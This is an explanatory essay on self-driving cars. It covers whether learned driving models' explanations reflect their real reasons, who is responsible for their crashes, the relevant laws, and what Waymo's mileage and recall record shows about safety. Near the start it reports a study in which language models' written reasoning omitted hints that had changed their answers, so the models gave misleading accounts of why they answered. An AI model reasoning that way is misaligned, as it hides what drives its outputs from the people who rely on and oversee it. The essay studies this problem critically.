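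Testing whether a model's stated reasons produce its driving requires changing the reasons and seeing whether the driving changes. For *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Xurui Song and colleagues built a large set of driving questions with written reasoning that matched the planned path, and trained several models on it. Removing the written reasoning made only a small difference to how well the models planned, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made a large difference. They concluded that the reasoning was mostly a by-product of training and did not produce the plan.

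That is fairly strong evidence about the models they trained. It may not apply to Alpamayo, which has a different design and was trained with an explicit reward for matching words to actions. But it shows that a model can give fluent, sensible reasons for a plan that hardly depends on them.

The written reasoning of general language models can also leave out what influenced their answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. In the rest, the reasoning gave a different route to the answer.

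People, too, can be wrong about the reasons for their choices. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings and denied that position had influenced them. It would be unreasonable to demand perfect explanations from a car when people don't give them either. Still, a company that offers explanations as evidence of its car's judgement should be able to show that they affect the driving.

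An engineer could test how much a sentence describing the scene influences the car's driving by using a simulator to replace "the cyclist is moving out" with "the cyclist is turning off" while leaving the video unchanged. If the car drives exactly as before, the sentence has no influence. If it speeds up towards a cyclist who is still visible, the sentence has too much influence, because one wrong word could cause a crash. A well-designed car would detect that the sentence didn't match the video and slow down.

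Engineers could test whether a car's explanations give the real reasons for its behaviour by changing the scene rather than the wording of the explanation. Suppose a car stops less often at crossings for pedestrians with darker skin, and each time it drives past one, it gives the explanation that the pedestrian was waiting on the kerb. Every explanation would be true, and an engineer who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The bias would appear only when someone compared the car's behaviour in scenes that were alike except for the pedestrian's skin colour.

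## Who answers for what a car has learned

Suppose a trained car passes a cyclist too closely and kills her. No engineer wrote that distance into the software, and the drivers whose recordings shaped it were passing other cyclists in other places years earlier. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that for some harms caused by learning machines, it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

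### Matthias's argument

The argument starts from the premise that people are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose how to act on them. For ordinary machines, the operating manual usually settles who met these conditions. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

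Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The operator didn't command this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. In conventional software, a programmer could find the faulty line and correct it, but a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so the only way to find out is to test it. If the machine also learns by trial and error while in service, mistakes are part of how it improves. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough knowledge or control to be justly blamed.

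Today's cars only partly fit this description. A company generally trains the network on its own computers, tests it, and sends the same version to every car, where it stays fixed until the next update. The company can therefore examine each version before release, which the lift's manufacturer could not do. But it still can't tell from inspecting the network what the network will do at a particular junction.

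Matthias gives statistics little weight. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will make no mistakes. That is true, but responsibility seldom requires such a guarantee. A carmaker that knows its fuel tanks tend to catch fire in rear-end collisions can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which customers would be injured.

Fleets also give a company a lot of knowledge about how its cars fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new software version misjudges oncoming traffic in one left turn in 100,000, and the fleet makes a million left turns a day. After a month, the company will have about 300 such misjudgements on record, most of them ending in a takeover or a near miss. If one eventually kills someone, the company will have had ample warning that a crash of that kind was likely, even though nobody could have foreseen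 that particular crash. The maker of a learned policy may therefore know far more about how it fails than the maker of an ordinary car would, even though a learned policy is harder to inspect than written rules.

### Whether copying everyone makes everyone responsible

Training on millions of drivers makes the gap in responsibility look wider. Removing any one driver's recordings would leave the network's behavior almost unchanged. None of the drivers knew what the network would do with their example, and the company did not choose any of their individual actions. One might conclude that the drivers taught the car together and so share responsibility for what it does.

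In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that people have to answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. A driver who rolled through a stop sign owed care to the people at that intersection, but she had no obligation to prevent a crash that happened years later because a company had trained another car on her driving. The company did have that obligation, because it decided which recordings to collect and which to filter out, how to score the results, and when the car was ready for the road.

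Kiener also denies that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death, and a third assassin would not reduce anyone's guilt. So even if the recorded drivers bore some responsibility, the company would bear no less. Sharing it among everyone would also leave the cyclist's family with nobody to question. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) similarly object that proposals to hold society at large responsible leave no one with a clear duty to account for anything.

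### Blame, explanation and payment

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. But the cyclist's family may want to know whom to blame, why the car hit her, and who will pay for their loss, and these questions can have different answers. An engineer who did nothing wrong may still owe them an explanation, and an insurer that had no part in the crash may owe them money.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) thinks the responsibility gap appears only if one imagines the car acting alone. He compares the car to a child who does most of the work in a bank robbery that an adult started and supervises. The adult is responsible for the robbery. Likewise, a person who is supervising a car and can take over is responsible for how it drives. If its makers monitor and update it to suit their own judgement of how it should drive, they are the main ones responsible.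 He adds that unpredictability alone excuses nobody, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous and random device must answer for what it does.

To decide which of the people involved is responsible, Nyholm would ask who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe its behaviour, and who understands broadly how it works. For a Tesla under human supervision, these questions don't all lead to the same party, since the driver can stop the car but Tesla sets the driving style and sees video from the whole fleet. Nyholm leaves such cases open. His account identifies who can explain the car's behaviour, and whom to blame if they were careless, but it doesn't settle who should pay. Control through updates is also limited. An engineer who can release a correction next month can't prevent a collision tonight, so she may be at fault for releasing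 the software too early but not for failing to brake.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, focus on the people who use such cars. They argue that it is wrong to blame someone for a crash they never had a real chance to prevent, and that a state which convicts such a person is in effect defaming them. They cite German figures of about one injury accident for every 1.46 million kilometres. At that rate, someone who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year would have to supervise the car for almost a century, on average, before a crash they needed to prevent, and few people could stay alert that long.

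People who use autonomous vehicles choose to put others at risk. They all impose a similar small risk, and the person whose car kills someone is only unluckier than the rest. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore want all users to share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. This ensures payment and deliberately avoids blaming users, but it doesn't require anyone to explain the crash. They would also limit manufacturers' liability enough to keep a life-saving technology on the market, except when a company knowingly sells a dangerous car. The level of that limit is very important because a company that pays little for its crashes has less reason to prevent them.

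Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a distinct responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma in which neither case leaves a gap. If a harm can be traced to a person, that person is responsible. If it can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, the demand to blame somebody was mistaken.

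This is a good answer about blame, but a family can reasonably ask why the cyclist died even if nobody was at fault. Tigard's broader view allows for that question because he regards responsibility as a flexible practice. Vallor and Vierkant report his point that people already hold one another to account when dogs bite unpredictably, and that they can demand better behaviour from automated systems in future. His view supports a duty to explain and improve, allows blame when someone is at fault, and leaves compensation to other rules.

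Kiener makes the strongest case for a duty to explain. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver would be callous to call it bad luck and say that it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he was driving carefully and could not stop. By the same reasoning, the engineers, testers, regulators and users of an autonomous vehicle may all owe the victim's family an answer. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias describes. But nobody can question all these people, and picking one of them arbitrarily would be unfair, so Kiener proposes that someone in a suitable position volunteer to answer.

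Vallor and Vierkant doubt that this is enough. People learn to act responsibly partly by facing the anger and grief of those they have hurt, and large organisations shield their members from both. In their example, a car drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and a fine for the company would not satisfy the victims.

These replies narrow Matthias's responsibility gap considerably. Nobody may deserve blame for some harms, because careful people could not have foreseen them, but human driving causes such harms too. The duties to explain a harm and to pay for it don't depend on foresight in the same way, so laws can assign them in advance.

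### The human operator in Tempe

People have sometimes blamed whoever was closest to the controls. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven entirely by Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that she had been looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

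The NTSB also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while their software was driving. Some months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators in each car to one.

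Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

Blaming Vasquez was fair by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's standard, because she had a real chance to intervene. But she was the only person prosecuted, and she had no say in the braking delay or how the software treated pedestrians. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. There was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because people at Uber had made each of the decisions that the NTSB criticised and could have foreseen that someone would cross the road outside a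 crosswalk.

### The Florida verdict

A civil court can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that he was supposed to supervise. He dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

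McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assessed the harm at $129 million and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages to Tesla's share of about $43 million, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that no car could have prevented the crash while the driver was pressing the accelerator. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict and refused to order a new trial.

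The jury found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla failed to warn of its dangers. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Neither argument depends on knowing why the software failed to stop for the Chevrolet. A court can therefore hold a company liable for where it lets a learned system drive and how it describes that system, even if nobody can explain what the system learned. The jury ordered Tesla to pay damages, and the punitive portion also expressed blame.

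### A crash report without its explanation

Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported in September 2026 on a fatal crash in Batavia, Illinois. A 2026 Tesla Model Y was turning left at 24 mph when it collided with a pickup that was going straight and had the right of way. In its report to the federal regulator, Tesla marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The turn suggests that the car was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since basic Autopilot doesn't turn at intersections. A human was supposed to be supervising, but the published details don't show what that person was doing.

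Tesla confirmed that it had video, the car's event recorder data, and other data sent from the car. Citing business confidentiality, it withheld from the public its narrative of the crash, which software version was running, and whether the system was approved for use on that road. The regulator can see the full report.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for those crashes, as it did in the Batavia report. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported a similarly redacted filing about a car that had crossed a median and killed a man.

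A crash narrative can change who has to answer for the crash, though a company may have good reasons to keep some technical details from its competitors. In May 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had released the narratives of all 17 of its robotaxi crashes after withholding them for most of a year. Most of the crashes were not the software's fault. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, at least two happened while a remote human operator was driving. One operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Without the narratives, a reader would naturally have blamed the software for both crashes.

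*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes to separate cases in which it is difficult to identify who is to blame from cases in which the wrong party has control. In Batavia, the public faces the first problem. The driver, the company or both may well have been at fault, but the evidence that would show it is not public. This difficulty has little to do with the novelty of machine learning.

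### How the law assigns responsibility

A legislature can decide who must answer for a car's driving without deciding whether the car is a moral agent. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this by requiring every self-driving car to have an authorised self-driving entity, typically its manufacturer or software developer. This company must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. That person must still take over when the car properly signals them to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

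The immunity matches Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's view that it is wrong to blame someone who had no real chance to intervene. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act provides for independent inspectors to explain why crashes happened, without assigning blame. It also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured.

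The government must write safety principles designed to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than average driving. A car that failed to yield to pedestrians in 13.3% of encounters, as the drivers in Austin did, would match its training data but could still fall short of the standard. The government plans to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so as of late 2026 there is no record of how well the Act's plan for assigning responsibility works.

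Germany has had rules for cars without drivers since July 2021. The owner must appoint a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and request the supervisor's approval. For example, if a broken-down van blocks the car's path on a road with a solid centre line, the supervisor decides whether the car may cross the line. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly.

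In Germany, a car's owner is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was at fault. The maximum liability for personal injury is €10 million if the car was driving itself, twice the usual limit. The owner's insurance must also cover the car's supervisor. This insurance secures compensation and spreads the cost among owners through their premiums, much as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed. A supervisor who approves a reckless manoeuvre can still be at fault, but it would be unfair to blame them for a collision if the car never referred the situation to them.

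In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has allowed officers to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice carries no automatic fine, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict the company's permit. This makes sense for a fleet running one program, because a fine for a single U-turn would mean little to a large company, but a pattern of notices could keep its cars off the road. If a Tesla makes the same turn under Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the human driver is still responsible and can get the ticket.

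### What crash logs can reconstruct

All these rules depend on evidence about what happened in the car. Event recorders typically store speed, steering and pedal use for a few seconds around a crash, and video and other records can add much more. These records are most useful for establishing who was driving. In another crash that Electrek examined, Tesla reported a speed of 104 mph with driver assistance engaged. The figure might be wrong, or the driver might have had a medical emergency and pressed the accelerator unintentionally. A reliable pedal record could help to decide between these explanations, but the public file is not enough to settle the question.

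Logs are less informative about why the software acted as it did. In Tempe, the NTSB could trace the failure to particular stages of a modular system, such as the discarded record of movement and the one-second delay, and then to the people who had designed them. An end-to-end network has no equivalent stages to examine. Its action at time $t$ is

$$a_t=\pi_\theta(o_t,h_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the sensors recorded, $h_t$ is whatever the network retained from earlier moments, and $\theta$ again stands for its adjustable numbers. A complete log gives $o_t$, $h_t$ and $a_t$. The software version identifies $\theta$, which is why it matters so much that Tesla withheld it for Batavia. Without the version, an outside investigator can't tell which network to test, or whether a later update corrected the fault.

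With all of this information, engineers can run the network again on the same input and see whether it makes the same decision, provided they also reproduce any random choices in the software. They can then alter the scene. If the network turns in front of the pickup at sunset but waits for the same pickup at noon, low sunlight was probably part of the cause. A victim's family could understand that explanation, but it doesn't identify the recordings from which the network learned to turn. Some methods estimate how much each training example influenced a decision, but for very large networks they take a lot of computation and are only approximate. The car's own statement of its reasons would not be conclusive either, because the statement may have had no effect on the driving.

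Anyone reconstructing a crash usually needs the company's cooperation. Electrek asked police in Moraine, Ohio, whether Tesla had given them its raw data on another Tesla crash or only its own interpretation. In the Florida case, Tesla had said it did not have a key set of data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it. German law reduces dependence on the company by specifying what a driverless car must record, including its position, speed and any manoeuvres the supervisor approved, and by giving the authorities a right to the data.

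Reconstruction can also test whether a crash was unforeseeable, as Matthias's argument requires. Investigators could test the version of the network involved in the crash on recordings the company had before releasing it, including near misses at similar junctions. If the network makes the same mistake in many of these recordings, the company could have found the fault and can be blamed for missing it. If it makes the mistake in none of them, that is some evidence that careful engineers would have missed it too, although the company would still owe the victim's family an explanation.

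## Whether experience can guarantee safety

Companies usually cite their cars' driving experience as evidence that the cars are safe, but people mean different things by "safe". Waymo claims that its cars are safer than human drivers on average. A road worker cares more about whether a car is safe in every foreseeable case, including when a lane is closed for repairs. Some engineers want a proof that the car can't cause a certain kind of crash as long as stated assumptions hold. A long driving record can establish that a car is safer than human drivers on average. It is much weaker evidence that the car is safe in every foreseeable case, and it can't provide the proof those engineers want, however many miles it covers.

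### How many miles a claim about deaths requires

Even a claim about averages takes a lot of driving when it concerns deaths, because deaths are rare per mile. If they occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $m$ miles without one is

$$P(\text{no deaths})=e^{-\lambda m}$$

Suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. Its owner could still have a clean record by luck, so the record is convincing only if such luck would be unlikely. The usual standard is a chance of 5% or less. Setting $e^{-\lambda m}=0.05$ and solving for $m$ gives

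$$m=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3.00}{\lambda}$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the American rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive 275 million miles without a death. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That raises the requirement to 294 million miles, because it takes longer to show that a machine is better when human driving is safer.

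Even a very safe fleet could fail this test. If its cars were 80% safer than human drivers, the expected number of deaths in 275 million miles would be 0.6, and the chance of at least one would be 45%. After one death, the fleet could still pass, but it would have to drive further. The condition becomes $e^{-\lambda m}(1+\lambda m)=0.05$, which gives $\lambda m=4.74$, or about 431 million miles at the 2025 rate.

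### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost exactly the distance the calculation requires, but the record includes at least one death, which Arizona Daily Star's *Data* found in federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one too. In August 2026, after the period the data cover, a man died in Dallas when a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports.

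The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark for a city taxi service. It covers freeways and country roads, and it spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle on the road. If a fleet's car collides with another car and one person dies, the fleet's rate counts the whole death against the fleet's miles alone. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes.

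Injuries are far more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
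| Injury when vehicles collided at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about 3 deaths over this distance, and a difference of one or two could easily be luck. By contrast, chance could move Waymo's 180 injury crashes by perhaps 27 either way, which would change the 82% by less than 3 percentage points. Since serious crashes fell so much, deaths probably fell too. But a fleet could have few crashes and still have an unusually deadly kind of failure, and these data can't yet rule that out.

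The method of comparison matters more here than chance. Waymo counts every injury crash in the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to the first 56.7 million miles. Because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

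The comparison group is everybody who drives in those places, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that many of these drivers have old cars, so comparing them with new cars full of sensors mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Emergency braking seems to be a small part of the explanation, because it mostly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, while Waymo's largest reduction is at intersections. Waymo also cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than cars built between 2018 and 2021.

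Nobody can yet compare Waymo's crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Applying Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver would require something like that comparison.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counted only crashes in the federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer such crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish how far their cars drive. Waymo's good record is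 not evidence about Tesla's cars, which have different sensors and software.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, they had usually been too cautious. In October 2025, a car that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, injuring two people. Waymo's comparison with human drivers apparently doesn't count this crash, because it excludes those in which nothing touches the Waymo, as police records omit vehicles that weren't touched. This exclusion keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out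 some of the harm an overcautious car can cause.

The crash record also reflects the whole service, including remote staff who can help the car on request and separate software that checks its planned path. Bryan Reimer of MIT, who studies automated vehicles, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes". The crash rates are therefore strong evidence that a driverless service can be safer than human drivers on city streets, but they can't show how safe its learned networks would be on their own.

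### When the road changes

A crash rate depends on which situations a car meets as well as on how it handles them. Let $p(s)$ be how often situation $s$ comes up per mile, and $c(s)$ the chance that the car causes harm when it does. The rate of harm is then

$$R=\sum_s p(s)\,c(s)$$

On new roads, distribution shift changes $p$. Suppose a car mishandles one in 50 closed lanes on any road. If closed lanes come up once in 100,000 miles on city streets, it will make this mistake once in 5 million miles. If they come up once in 1,000 miles on freeways, it will make the mistake once in 50,000 miles, even though it drives no worse. If $c$ stays the same and no situation is more than $k$ times as common on the new roads as on the old ones, the rate of harm can be at most $k$ times as high. But if a situation never arose on the old roads, the old record sets no limit. The limit also doesn't apply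 when the car drives three times as fast, because $c$ changes.

Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, after years of testing there. Starting in April 2026, its cars in California and Arizona drove past signs marking closed freeway ramps and into construction zones more than a dozen times, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled the fleet in June to update the software, and began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

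The cars then repeated the mistake. Waymo's filing lists eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo changed its operating limits on 6 November to keep its cars away from closures, but three more drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

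On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars still carry passengers on other roads, and it is testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had no final fix for closed lanes.

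That is one of several recalls in a year. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the latest two and the continuing trouble with school buses.

| Recall | Problem | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Most known violations came after the software update; NHTSA is investigating nearly 3,000 cars |
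| May 2026, about 3,800 cars | Entering flooded roads with higher speed limits | Waymo restricted the cars' operation as an interim measure |
| June 2026, about 3,900 cars | Entering freeway construction zones | Waymo updated the software; similar incidents followed from October |
| November 2026, 4,488 cars | Entering and continuing in closed freeway lanes | No final fix; freeway rides suspended |
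| November 2026, 4,488 cars | Misreading hand signals from police at intersections | Waymo finished the update on 6 November |

The comparison behind Waymo's 82% figure leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, so the figure does not contradict California's ban. Almost all of the evidence comes from streets, where a car that cannot handle a situation can usually stop without much danger. At 70 mph a car covers 94 metres in three seconds, which may be less time than a remote assistant needs to answer a question. The journalist Andrew Hawkins makes both points in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways* (2026), and adds that human drivers would have no trouble with most of these situations.

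Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blames the way the cars learn. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports his view that Waymo has had trouble with details such as a gap between two cones since it moved to end-to-end AI trained on examples. Such a system can go wrong when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar context. His diagnosis is plausible, but he is an outsider. Waymo still keeps an explicit description of the objects around the car, and a hand-written program can also misread a gap between cones.

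The mileage formula also shows why a good overall record can coexist with failures like these. To be 95% confident that a car mishandles fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, a tester needs to see it handle about 3,000 in a row without a mistake. The same applies to school buses, flooded roads and police hand signals. Waymo's millions of miles include many red lights, but far fewer cases in which a passing vehicle briefly hides an officer standing in an intersection.

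### When the software changes

Reimer also cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the system on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that researchers also pool data when they study emergency braking from several manufacturers, and that most of its miles are recent because the service has grown so fast. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's effect to date, but a passenger can't use the result to judge whether the latest update was an improvement.

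Suppose a company retrains its network every two months and drives 30 million miles between updates. At Waymo's overall rate, it would expect about 20 injury crashes per release, so it would probably notice within the two months if a new release doubled that rate. It couldn't detect a doubling in deaths that quickly, since even human drivers would cause only about 0.3 deaths over that distance. To reach 272 million miles on one version, the company would have to leave the software unchanged for a year and a half, even if it found faults.

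Retraining can also have side effects. For example, extra examples of closed lanes might change how the car passes cyclists. Companies therefore test each new version on old recordings and in simulators before releasing it. Waymo uses such tests to evaluate every release against acceptance criteria, then checks its road record to see whether the process worked. These tests can catch faults that resemble earlier ones, but they can miss others, since the June update to Waymo's software presumably passed its tests too.

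### A formula for following distance

Engineers who want to guarantee safety can try to prove it mathematically. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS expresses a few common-sense rules as mathematics, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is limited. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. Because not everyone does, RSS guarantees only that a car following them will never cause a collision, according to the model's definition of blame.

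The rule for following another car gives the flavour of the method. The rear car is travelling at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at $a$ until then. After that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The smallest safe distance is

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

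or zero if this comes out negative. Take two cars at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², gentlest braking of 4 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s². Before it responds, the rear car covers 7.9 metres and speeds up to 16.5 metres per second. It then needs 34.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 metres, so the safe distance is 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 27.8 metres. At this speed that is a gap of just under two seconds, close to what driving instructors recommend.

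A simple proof shows that if the gap starts at 27.8 metres or more, and the rear car brakes as required whenever the gap shrinks to the safe distance for its current speed, nothing the front car does within the stated limits can lead to a collision. This holds however the rear car chose its speed, so a company can let a learned network drive and have a short program check the gap and override the network when necessary. This is a hybrid design, like the rulebooks and duty-of-care zones, and the guarantee comes entirely from the hand-written program.

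The proof depends just as completely on the numbers that go into it, as a few changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 30.7 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 39.2 m |
| Front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead | 41.9 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 42.9 m |

If the road is wetter than the software assumes, a car that follows the formula and keeps exactly 27.8 metres back will still hit the one in front at about 18 mph. A car that allowed for slow responses, wet roads and sudden stops all at once would leave such a long gap that other drivers would keep pulling into it. Experience can help engineers choose more reasonable limits, because recordings from a large fleet can show how hard people brake and how often they brake harder than 8 m/s².

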